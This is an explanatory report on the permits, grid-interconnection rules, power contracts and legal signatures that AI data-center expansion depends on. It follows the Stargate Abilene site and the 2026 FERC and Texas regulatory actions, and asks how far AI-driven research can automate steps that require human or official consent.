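# Permits, power contracts and legal signatories as human steps in scaling AI development

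## What AI developers need from outside the laboratory

AI developers train and run their models on specialized chips in data centers, which supply the chips with electricity and remove their heat. To add computing power, a developer or its suppliers need land, a connection to the electricity grid, government permits, and contracts with utilities, chip sellers and builders. Many of these steps require a person, a human-run firm or a public official to act, by law or custom. For example, a company officer signs a lease, and a county board votes on a site. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which raises the question of how far automation can go when the next step requires a person outside the laboratory.

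### Better software and more hardware

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The definition covers new algorithms and training procedures as well as better hardware. Work on hardware requires very different things from the outside world than work on algorithms and training does.

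Software-only progress is improvement through better algorithms and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a team finds a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation. It can start training a better model the same week, on machines the company already has, without approval from anyone outside the company. Researchers still need chips to test their ideas, but they do not have to wait for new ones.

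Developers add hardware because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold each year. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After two more years of such growth, a leading model would need about 2.5 million, or somewhat fewer if training runs lasted longer. One Nvidia server rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts of electricity, about as much as 100 American homes.

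The more hardware a developer wants, the longer it waits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for renting less than $30 million worth of chips and about half a year for buying up to $1 billion worth. It estimates one to two years for a data center costing around $3 billion, and two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Projects this large require construction, and most of the people who must agree to it work for other organizations.

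The two largest projects have passed a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest site, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 and a campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The 99 sites on the list totaled 15.7 gigawatts.

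Rankings like this go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. The capacity figures are also estimates, mostly from satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction on that chart, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

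### From a site in Texas to a training run

Abilene is a good case to follow because public filings and satellite images give dates for most of its history. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. OpenAI does not own the land or run the buildings. Lancium, an energy technology company, developed the site, and Crusoe, a data center developer, is putting up the buildings. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

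Work on the site began before the AI project. Connect CRE's *Renewable Energy-Powered Data Center Campus is Abilene's Largest* reported that the city and Taylor County had approved a Lancium campus, subject to final negotiations with the county, the city and the local development corporation. The campus would start at 200 megawatts and could grow past a gigawatt. When Crusoe came with larger plans, the three public bodies announced an amendment to their agreements with Lancium, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene.

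The site also needed interconnection, the study, agreement and construction by which a power plant or large electricity user joins the grid. This required approval from American Electric Power (AEP), the local utility, and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation filed with the state's utility commission, described the campus's 1,200 megawatts as "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT". Lancium also reported that new requests from large users across ERCOT had outpaced approvals by more than 1,300 percent over the past year. Lancium was arguing for new transmission lines, so it had a reason to make the backlog look bad, but it took the figures from ERCOT's own queue.

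To avoid depending on the grid alone, Crusoe planned a 360-megawatt gas plant beside the data center, which needed permission from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to emit pollutants. Getting that permission took six days, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power supply. The article puts the application about five months before Stargate was announced in January 2025, but Cleanview's project page, *Stargate Abilene*, gives the date as January 2025. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* also dates the permission to 2024 and attributes the speed to the developers' use of minor permits, which require no environmental study, public notice or comment period.

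Permission to connect is separate from a contract for electricity. The contract requires a buyer and a seller to agree on price, quantity and duration, and each side needs someone with the authority to commit it. These commitments can be long. Lancium told the Texas commission that data center customers could sign 15-year purchase agreements, which would let the builders of new power plants raise money.

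The project's backers also had to commit capital. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* describes a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, with nearly 5,000 workers on the site at peak. The chips were a separate and larger purchase. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the cost of the finished campus, including its computing equipment, at $31.2 billion.

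Contractors began clearing land around the end of May 2024, and the first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025. Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and first operation, for interior work, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if power or cooling is late. Energization, when the utility or the on-site plant starts to supply the building with power, happens during this period. Crusoe (2025) said that it energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction, and on 30 September 2025 it announced that the campus was running early training workloads. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that the first building was fully operational at about that date, but the second not until late December.

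The first training work ran about sixteen months after land clearing. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings started up around 1 November 2026, so the full 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling and other loads, took 29 months. The New Carlisle campus took a similar time. Amazon's contractors began clearing land in February 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and the site passed a gigawatt in March 2026, on grid power, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis.

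These durations understate how long the process takes, because they count only from the start of site work. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and enlarged in 2024, that could power the first two buildings. A developer starting from an empty field would not have one. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data center in most American markets, compared with a national average wait of four years for power.

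### Four kinds of human step

The people who acted at Abilene took four kinds of step, even where each step ended with a signature.

A signature requirement is a rule or custom that an authorized person must sign a document before it takes effect. The 2025 transfer of the campus's air permits to a new owner, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, involved such a requirement. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) contains the paperwork sent to the state regulator. (Longhorn is the campus's name in the permit files.) One form names a Crusoe director as the association's representative and requires two signatures, one from the official delegating the authority and one from the director receiving it.

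The association, which holds the permits, is a legal person, meaning an entity, such as a company, that can legally hold rights, own property and be sued. The two signatories who sign for it are natural persons, the legal term for human beings.

Professional certification goes further because a qualified or responsible person signs a statement that work or information is correct, and is accountable if it is not. In the same bundle of papers, the director certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the statements in the ownership form are "true, accurate, and complete". An engineer makes a similar certification by sealing a structural drawing. The two kinds of signature often appear on the same page. The delegation form also contains a certification, so one signature serves both purposes.

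A project that needs official approval is not allowed to proceed until a public authority or grid operator outside the project grants it. Cleanview reports that in March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to another Stargate site, on the border with Mexico.

Counterparty consent is the agreement of another firm that is free to refuse. When AI companies wanted more of the large gas turbines that utilities use, the three leading manufacturers said they did not plan to expand production much, and waiting times grew to as long as seven years. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines instead. The customer can also decline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

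Most stages of a project combine several of the four:

| Stage | Who must act | Main kinds of human step |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowner, city and county bodies | Counterparty consent, official approval, signature |
| Grid request | Utility and grid operator | Official approval, signature |
| Permits | Applicant's responsible official, state and local agencies | Professional certification, official approval |
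| Power contract | Electricity seller and buyer | Counterparty consent, signature |
| Chip order | Chip seller and buyer | Counterparty consent, signature |
| Construction | Lenders, builders, engineers, inspectors | Counterparty consent, professional certification, official approval |
| Energization | Utility or grid operator | Official approval |

Signatures, certifications and approvals differ in practice in how long they take and whether they can be refused. A signature takes minutes once a willing person with authority has the document. A certification takes as long as the checking it requires, and the signatory has something to lose by skipping that work. An approval took six days for the gas plant at Abilene but can take years elsewhere, and the authority may refuse it or stop issuing approvals altogether. Argus Media's *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026) reports that in August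 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new data centers seeking to join the Texas grid until regulators had completed an audit.

If a supplier refuses a developer, the developer can look for another supplier or another machine, as Crusoe did with its turbines. But if the planned route for a pipeline crosses land controlled by a single public office and that office refuses, the developer has no other office to ask, although it may be able to change the route or move the project.

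### Two questions about automation

In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could sustain themselves without human labor. Lee expects physical constraints to delay this for decades, partly because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time however good the software is. Cotra asks about an easier case, in which AI systems direct people through cameras and earpieces. Lee grants that this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. They have manual work in mind, but the arrangement has a counterpart in office work, where an AI system prepares a contract or permit application and a person signs it.

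The first question is whether AI systems can get through these steps with the help of human signatories, people who sign, certify or appear in their own names for decisions that an AI system prepared or made. The answer depends partly on what the law lets software do for itself. American law already gives some effect to the acts of electronic agents, which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action.

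The second question is whether these steps limit automation no matter how capable the AI becomes. It stays open even if willing signatories are easy to find, because they cannot supply the consent of a utility or a land office. The answer also depends on what "automating AI research" means. Toner and colleagues put raising money and buying or renting hardware outside the core functions of AI research, but note that the overall process relies on them.

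## Connecting a data center to the electricity grid

Before a large data center can draw power from the grid, the grid operator has to check whether nearby lines and power plants can supply it, and someone has to pay for any missing capacity. Abilene's developer completed this process early. Most developers who want a connection today are waiting in a queue, and in most of Texas the queue has largely stopped moving.

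Grid operators' rules generally did not distinguish between gradual growth in demand and the sudden arrival of a very large customer (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Regulators spent much of 2026 writing separate rules for large loads, meaning electricity users big enough to need their own grid study. The threshold is 50 megawatts in new federal orders and 75 megawatts in Texas. Some of the new rules are in force, and others are still proposals.

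### From application to energization

A request usually reaches the grid operator through the local utility. For ERCOT's first group study, the developer and the utility submitted separate material on each project, two weeks apart. The developer's material included dynamic models, which simulate how the site's equipment will behave when grid voltage or frequency suddenly changes. A computer runs the model, but ERCOT's reviewers have to decide whether it is adequate. According to the legal news site Mondaq, they could not finish reviewing the submissions by ERCOT's deadline of 7 August 2026. A developer whose model falls short normally has 24 days to correct it.

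The developer must also show site control, the legal right to use the land. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* lists a lease and a property deed as examples of proof that Texas accepts. Software can match names to parcels, but a landowner must agree to the deal, and the grid operator decides whether the documents are sufficient.

The developer next provides financial security, which is money or a guarantee that it stands to lose if it drops the project. ERCOT required $50,000 per megawatt from most applicants by 24 July, according to Mondaq (2026). At that rate, a 75-megawatt project, the smallest that counts as a large load in Texas, had to put up $3.75 million, and a one-gigawatt project $50 million.

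Texas is still discussing how much of that money a developer would lose by withdrawing its request. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule that would deduct the utility's costs to date and refund 20 percent of the rest. If a developer had put up $50 million for a one-gigawatt request and the utility had spent $5 million on it, the developer would get back $9 million of the remaining $45 million and lose the other $36 million. Legislators and others have objected, and the state's utility commission may allow larger refunds.

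These sums should discourage speculators who only want to hold a place in the queue, but they hardly matter to a company that intends to build. A campus the size of Abilene would need a deposit of about $60 million, roughly 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the finished site.

The engineering study relies on computers more than any other step does. Engineers add the new load to a model of the grid and simulate what happens. A thermal study checks whether any line or transformer would carry enough current to overheat. A short-circuit study calculates the current that would flow during a fault, which circuit breakers must be able to interrupt. A stability study checks whether the grid returns to steady operation after a disturbance, such as the loss of a large power plant.

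People choose what goes into the simulation, and one of the most important choices is which other projects to include. If engineers study requests one at a time, a withdrawal near the front of the queue can change the results for everyone behind it. ERCOT decided instead to study large projects as a group, so that it could see their combined demand and divide the available capacity among them. Engineers must also choose a remedy for each problem they find, such as building a new line or taking a cheaper measure like fitting an existing line with wires that carry more current.

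The study identifies which upgrades a project makes necessary, but regulators decide, mostly on grounds of fairness, how much of the cost falls on the developer and how much on other customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a proposal by the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. Customers across the region would share the cost of upgrades up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection point, whichever is less. The $25 million limit would apply to any project larger than 50 megawatts. If a one-gigawatt data center needed $200 million of upgrades at one connection point, its owner would be responsible for $175 million.

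The parties then sign an interconnection agreement. In November 2026 the staff of the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked for comments on a standard form. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the contract would have two parties if the customer's retail utility also provides the transmission service, and three if it does not. The developer would pay the full cost of the facilities that connect its project, and ERCOT could reallocate the project's transmission capacity in specified circumstances. A standard form leaves less to negotiate, but every party still has to sign. The staff also asked whether to prohibit developers from transferring the agreement. Such a ban could matter for projects like Abilene, where the air permits passed to a new owner in 2025.

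Faster studies do not shorten the time utilities then need to build the lines, substations and transformers. ERCOT planned to publish a transmission plan for its first group in fall 2027, and applicants expect most of the projects seeking connection to be operating by 2030, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

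Finally, the grid operator gives permission to energize. ERCOT runs a stability assessment every quarter for projects that are about to start up. A project in the August assessment, for example, can start drawing power in the following January to March at the earliest. ERCOT must also confirm that the project meets its other conditions before it can do so. Some conditions continue after energization. Climate Solutions Law, a law firm's blog, reports that large loads in SPP must let the transmission operator disconnect them remotely and may not change their demand by more than 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would take 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

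### Who has jurisdiction

In most of the United States, the federal and state governments share authority over these steps. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. States regulate retail sales and local distribution, and decide where power plants may go. Data centers have usually bought power as retail customers, so states mainly oversaw their connection to the grid.

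In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads to the transmission system. FERC has since asserted exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, the studies that precede it, and the cost of the network upgrades. As Wilson and Li explain, states still control retail terms, which companies may serve retail customers, and the siting and construction of the projects. A developer can therefore satisfy the grid operator's federal rules and still need state or local approval.

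In Texas, ERCOT's grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees it instead. FERC's recent orders also don't cover much of the Southeast and Northwest and part of the Southwest, where utilities run their own transmission systems. National Law Review (2026) notes that FERC has encouraged but not required those utilities to adopt similar reforms.

### FERC's orders and the grid operators' answers

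On 18 June 2026 FERC issued "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, requiring each to justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones. The six are PJM in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, the Midcontinent operator MISO, SPP, and the operators for California (CAISO), New York (NYISO) and New England (ISO-NE). Together they serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand.

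FERC's baseline definition of a large load is a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The Department of Energy had suggested a 20-megawatt threshold. Operators may propose other definitions if they can defend them. Co-located data centers, which connect directly to a power plant on their own side of the grid connection, fall into a separate category.

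FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026), a one-page summary, counts five areas of reform:

- application and study procedures designed for large loads
- protection for other customers against paying for upgrades that a large load makes necessary
- rules for co-location and other on-site generation
- transmission services for customers that can reduce their demand on request
- coordinated studies of large loads and the new power plants built near them to serve them

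On the first of these, Wilson and Li report that FERC's orders set out study times of 60 to 90 days.

Many in the industry had expected a single national rule. Wilson and Li think that separate orders are more likely to survive court challenges from states, because each one applies to an operator that FERC already regulates. However, developers still face different rules in each region. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026), *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, in the trade publication Utility Dive.

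Answers were originally due on 17 August. According to National Law Review, the orders let operators ask by 3 August for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare their own proposals, which moved the last date to 16 November. FERC warned that it would strongly disfavor requests for further extensions. ISO-NE filed on Friday 13 November, and PJM, MISO, CAISO and NYISO filed the following Monday. SPP planned to file by the end of that week, and all six operators had filed by 1 December.

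On 9 October, while the operators were preparing these filings, FERC rejected most of an earlier plan for connecting data centers and other large loads from PJM, the country's largest grid operator. The rejected parts included a proposed interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules. The plan would also have let PJM cut power to large loads that did not have matching new generation. FERC found that this curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

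Under its November proposal, the Fast Energization Process, PJM would study power plants and large loads together in a single 12-month cycle. It currently studies them separately, in a process that takes about two years. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, two rounds of screening and one full study would replace three complete system impact studies. PJM would also keep a registry of existing large loads so that it could identify and study any increase in their demand.

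The first results would not come until around the end of 2028. PJM asked for a ruling within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, starting a 12-month cycle. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had already told PJM's board in October that a combined process could complicate connection and lengthen delays.

Faster studies also don't increase the supply of electricity. PJM is about 6.8 gigawatts short, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. PJM's spokesman said that neither generation nor transmission was being added fast enough, and that the speed of the studies was the part its planners could influence.

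The other operators proposed different remedies. MISO proposed standard agreements for recovering upgrade costs from large customers, while ISO-NE added an exit fee. ISO-NE would also require large customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply with them. FERC has just rejected PJM's version of this bring-your-own-capacity rule, so it is unclear whether ISO-NE's will survive. NYISO would offer several levels of service, including one for sites that draw nothing from the grid. In California, local utilities would continue to manage connections, with a new temporary option for flexible customers.

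FERC has not yet ruled on these proposals. Comment periods were open at the start of December, and the energy research organization RMI calculated that parties would have until about 15 December to respond to filings made at the extended deadline. For its own plan, PJM asked for a 60-day comment period that runs into January.

### The Texas pause

Texas had moved faster than the federal regulators. On 18 June 2026, the day of FERC's orders, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of loads of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT was then tracking requests for more than 438 gigawatts. By August, requests had reached about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

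Nobody expects all of the requested load to appear, because developers can request connections in several places and build in only one, and the queue includes requests even when the developer hasn't secured land or money. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Batch Zero was supposed to identify the serious projects and then determine what the grid needed to serve them.

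ERCOT was due to tell applicants on 7 August how it had classified their projects. But on 3 August, Governor Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to verify and audit all data centers moving through the process before any more could advance. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped authorizing data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to energize.

Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause did not cover data centers under construction that already had approval to connect. The pause also exempted sites that generate all their own power without a grid connection and sites in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

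ERCOT had already planned to check applicants' claims while the study was running and to remove projects if it found serious errors. The governor's directive put the checks first. Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) describes verification as now a "gating item", which a project must pass before its study can begin. The delay therefore came from the checks, not from the speed of ERCOT's computer simulations.

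#### What applicants must attest

Verification starts with attestations, in which applicants formally state that their projects meet the conditions for Batch Zero. ERCOT's rules require these from the "interconnecting large load entity", the company that wants the connection. Mondaq's account of the rules does not specify which officer must sign for the company.

ERCOT sends its questions to the company through the local utility. The company should be ready to support its attestation with records of site control, financial security, completed studies, agreements and ownership. If ERCOT finds something inconsistent, it must notify the company and give it a reasonable opportunity to explain. ERCOT will remove the project from Batch Zero if it decides the attestation was materially false or if the company does not respond in time. ERCOT did not expect to open applications for the next group,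 Batch 1, until summer 2027, so a removed project could lose a year or more.

The attestation resembles a professional certification, but ERCOT's announced penalty falls on the project, and so on the company's investment, rather than on the signer. An AI system could assemble the records and check them for inconsistencies before ERCOT does, but the company would still lose its place if the system made a material mistake that nobody caught.

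The governor's directive also requires developers to disclose "all ownership and controlling interests". Developers often create a separate company for each project, so the applicant's name alone may reveal little about who is behind the project. The disclosure requirement is in the second part of the audit, which collects information on how each project affects the surrounding community. This part also covers water use, noise, tax incentives and power supply, and extends to data centers as small as 25 megawatts.

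ERCOT has less power over this second part. National Law Review reported in August that the state would refuse to connect projects that did not meet the audit's transparency requirements. However, ERCOT's filing did not make answering the community questions a condition of eligibility for Batch Zero, and said only that its report would note any failure to respond. At a legislative hearing on 19 August, state regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary attestations.

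#### What the audit found

In September, ERCOT published a preliminary sorting of the requests. It admitted 362 large loads to Batch Zero and excluded 373, which together had requested about 302 gigawatts. KERA News put the admitted loads at 191.8 gigawatts, around twice the state's record demand. *Texas Large Loads*, published later in National Law Review, gives a slightly higher total, with 66.4 gigawatts from 204 projects in the top tier and 127.9 gigawatts from 158 in the second. ERCOT warned that the numbers would change as applicants disputed its decisions.

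ERCOT then surveyed 461 data centers, 247 large and 214 medium-sized, about their community impact. The count later rose to 465, and 93 percent had responded by 5 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By 3 December, 95 percent had responded. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential but then asked the developers for permission to publish them. Only six projects had indicated they were willing, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported. ERCOT thought developers might be worried about revealing exact locations and agreed to ask for the county instead.

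ERCOT had not finished the audit by 3 December. It planned to do so by 10 December and present the findings to the commission on 17 December, when the pause would have lasted four and a half months. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause.

Some news reports suggested otherwise because a different pause had ended. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT completed its review. When some permits went through anyway, the regulator shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for its staff to review. By 16 November it was issuing permits again, although ERCOT had finished gathering community information but had not delivered its findings. Those permits allow construction or emissions but do not provide a grid connection.

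Completing the audit may restart the queue only briefly. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until legislators could pass stricter rules. A project that has its land, deposit and paperwork in order and passes verification may therefore still have to wait for the legislature.

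### Shortening the wait with on-site power or flexible demand

A developer can avoid the queue by building its own power plant and not connecting to the grid. In Texas, such a site generally falls outside ERCOT's interconnection process, although it may have to register with the Public Utility Commission. After the August pause, Mondaq (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT. They would still need air permits, a fuel supply and gas turbines, which are scarce.

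Most developers also want a grid connection, for backup or later growth, and flexible demand can help them get one sooner. Utilities build the grid to cope with the few hours when demand is highest or a major line is out of service. A data center that agrees to use less power in those hours, by slowing its computers or switching to its own generators, may be able to connect before the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service.

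FERC has been pushing PJM to offer new services for co-located loads since December 2025, when it found PJM's rules for them unjust and unreasonable. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes three. Under the interim service, a data center draws power when the grid has spare capacity and moves to ordinary service once the grid upgrades are complete. With firm contract demand, it reserves a fixed amount of power and draws no more than that. With non-firm contract demand, PJM may cut the reserved amount, which can be as little as zero.

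PJM originally wanted to introduce these services in June 2029 because it needed time to change its markets and software. FERC urged it to find an earlier date, and in November PJM proposed 16 March 2027. Customers would have to show that they could reduce their electricity use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end that customer's service after a second failure.

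Co-location still requires many approvals. A power plant that already has a grid connection needs a new study from PJM before it can serve a data center beside it. The owner may not change the facilities until that study is complete and an amended interconnection agreement is in effect. PJM and the transmission owners must also approve the equipment that keeps the data center within its agreed limit. FERC required this equipment because it was not convinced that financial penalties alone would make customers cut their demand.

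On-site generation will also save less money than it used to. PJM's customers could previously subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand used to calculate their transmission charges. FERC has accepted a 50-megawatt limit on this deduction at each location, with exemptions for existing contracts and some industrial plants. Under ordinary transmission service, a one-gigawatt data center that generated all its own power would therefore pay as if it took 950 megawatts from the grid. The new contract-demand services would let it pay for a smaller reservation if it could reliably keep its grid use within that amount.

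SPP already offers a faster way to connect new power plants that serve a nearby large load. It completes the system impact study in 90 days, or 30 to 60 days more if it has to repeat the work. The developer must pay a study deposit of up to $500,000 and show site control. The plant can be no more than two substations away from the data center, and its output may not normally exceed the data center's forecast demand. The agreement ends five years after the plant starts commercial operation, so an owner who wants to stay connected must also go through the ordinary process.

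SPP also has a service of up to seven years for data centers that can accept interruptions, and has proposed another for customers that respond to prices. Under the proposal, SPP would cut a customer's use to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. It would offer this service only where the grid needed no upgrades. Without enough generators or batteries, a developer would have to stop its chips during those hours.

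## Land-use, building and air permits

Every data center needs permission to use its site and put up its buildings, and on-site power plants also need air permits. In the United States, cities and counties usually control land use and construction, while state and local agencies issue most air permits.

Special-use permits are usually discretionary, which means officials weigh competing interests and may refuse. Building permits are largely ministerial, so officials must approve any application that meets listed conditions. Air permits fall in between, because the agency applies numerical limits but also judges which pollution controls a plant can reasonably install.

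### Zoning and special-use permits

A zoning ordinance divides a city or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for a site's district includes data centers, the developer can apply directly for a building permit. Otherwise, it has to ask for a rezoning, which changes the rules for that parcel, or a special-use permit, which allows a use that the ordinance lets officials decide on case by case.

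The application includes a site plan showing the buildings, generators and substation, often with studies of noise, traffic and water use. Planning staff check that it is complete, consult other departments such as fire and water, and write a recommendation. The local government then notifies the public. Texas's Local Government Code, for example, requires a city to publish notice of a zoning hearing at least 15 days before it and to write to property owners within 200 feet at least 10 days before.

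Neighbors can speak at the hearing. A planning commission usually makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board votes. The council or board can attach conditions, such as a limit on generator noise, or reject the project even if the application is flawless.

The losing side can go to court. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, opponents have 30 days to challenge a rezoning or special exception (the state's term for a special-use permit). The developer can start work in the meantime, but it may lose its investment if a judge voids the approval.

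### Building permits

To get a building permit, the developer submits construction drawings, which in most places must carry an engineer's or architect's seal. Plan reviewers check the drawings against the building, fire and electrical codes and return a list of corrections. A large project often goes through several rounds. Texas cities have 45 days to grant or deny the permit or explain in writing why they have not decided.

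Many cities will approve the foundations while still reviewing the rest of the building. The developer then pours concrete at its own risk, because the city has not promised to approve what goes on top.

An inspector has to see the reinforcing steel before concrete covers it and the wiring before workers close the walls, so a late inspector can leave a crew idle. After the final inspections, the city issues a certificate of occupancy, which lets the owner use the building. Many codes also allow a temporary certificate, so one part can open while work continues on another.

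### Air permits for turbines and generators

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air standards and approves the state and local programs that issue most air permits. The type of permit depends on a site's potential to emit, which is the amount of pollution its equipment could produce in a year at full capacity, or a lower amount if an enforceable limit requires it.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil rights organization's lawsuit over xAI's turbines, sets out the emissions thresholds for a gas plant like xAI's. In an area that meets national air standards, the plant is a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, such as the nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog. It is also a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde, or 25 tons a year of all hazardous pollutants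 combined.

Backup generators count too, although they rarely run. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* gives 500 hours a year as a reasonable default for estimating an emergency generator's potential emissions. Suppose a diesel generator emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. At 500 hours it could emit 10 tons a year, so 25 generators would reach the 250-ton threshold. If the agency assumed they ran all year, two would exceed it.

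A developer can also stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on emissions or operating hours, which makes the facility a "synthetic minor source", as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains. Such a limit suits backup generators better than a plant that has to run continuously. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At that rate they would reach 250 tons in 54 days.

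A major source needs a permit before construction. The applicant uses computer models to show that its emissions will not cause or worsen a violation of national standards. The agency then decides, case by case, what emissions limit the best available controls could achieve, taking cost and energy use into account. For a gas turbine, one such control is selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

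The agency publishes a draft permit and normally takes public comments for 30 days. The final permit limits emissions for as long as the plant runs and requires the owner to monitor and report them. In Mississippi, the owner must also certify that construction is complete before the plant starts operating.

Smaller sources usually need only a minor permit, like the one that Abilene's gas plant got in six days.

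### Which waits can shrink

The Clean Air Act gives an agency one year to decide on a major permit once the application is complete, and Virginia gives a county board up to 12 months to decide on a rezoning. Both can decide sooner, but notice and comment periods are legal minimums, and a court may throw out the decision if a city shortens one.

| Permit | Minimum wait set by law | Waiting that faster work can shorten |
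|---|---|---|
| Zoning or special use | Notice before the hearing, for example 15 days in Texas | Studies, staff review, revised plans |
| Building | Usually none | Drawings, plan review, corrections, inspections |
| Major air permit | Normally 30 days for public comment | Modeling, missing data, drafting, replies to comments |

Appeal windows are also fixed, but they delay only developers that want certainty before they build. Meeting calendars cause delays too, because when a county board votes once a month, an application that is ready a day late has to wait for the next meeting.

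The law fixes about one month of the process for a major air permit, which can take a year or more. An applicant that used AI to prepare its models and answer questions could save some of the remaining time, but the agency's staff would still have to review the work. The one-year limit starts only when the agency accepts the application as complete, so missing data can add months that do not count toward it.

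### When federal environmental review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. A private company that builds a data center on private land, with private money and state and local permits, usually needs no NEPA review, even if the project is large. Air permits do not trigger a review either, because federal law exempts actions under the Clean Air Act.

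The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) can apply if the project uses federal land, receives federal funding or needs certain federal permits, such as one from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands. A gas pipeline to the site could require an environmental review even if the data center itself does not.

The lightest form of review places a project in a category that the agency has already found to have little effect. An environmental assessment takes longer, and an environmental impact statement takes longest. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took a median of three and a half years. In 2023, Congress limited assessments to one year and impact statements to two, though agencies can extend these deadlines.

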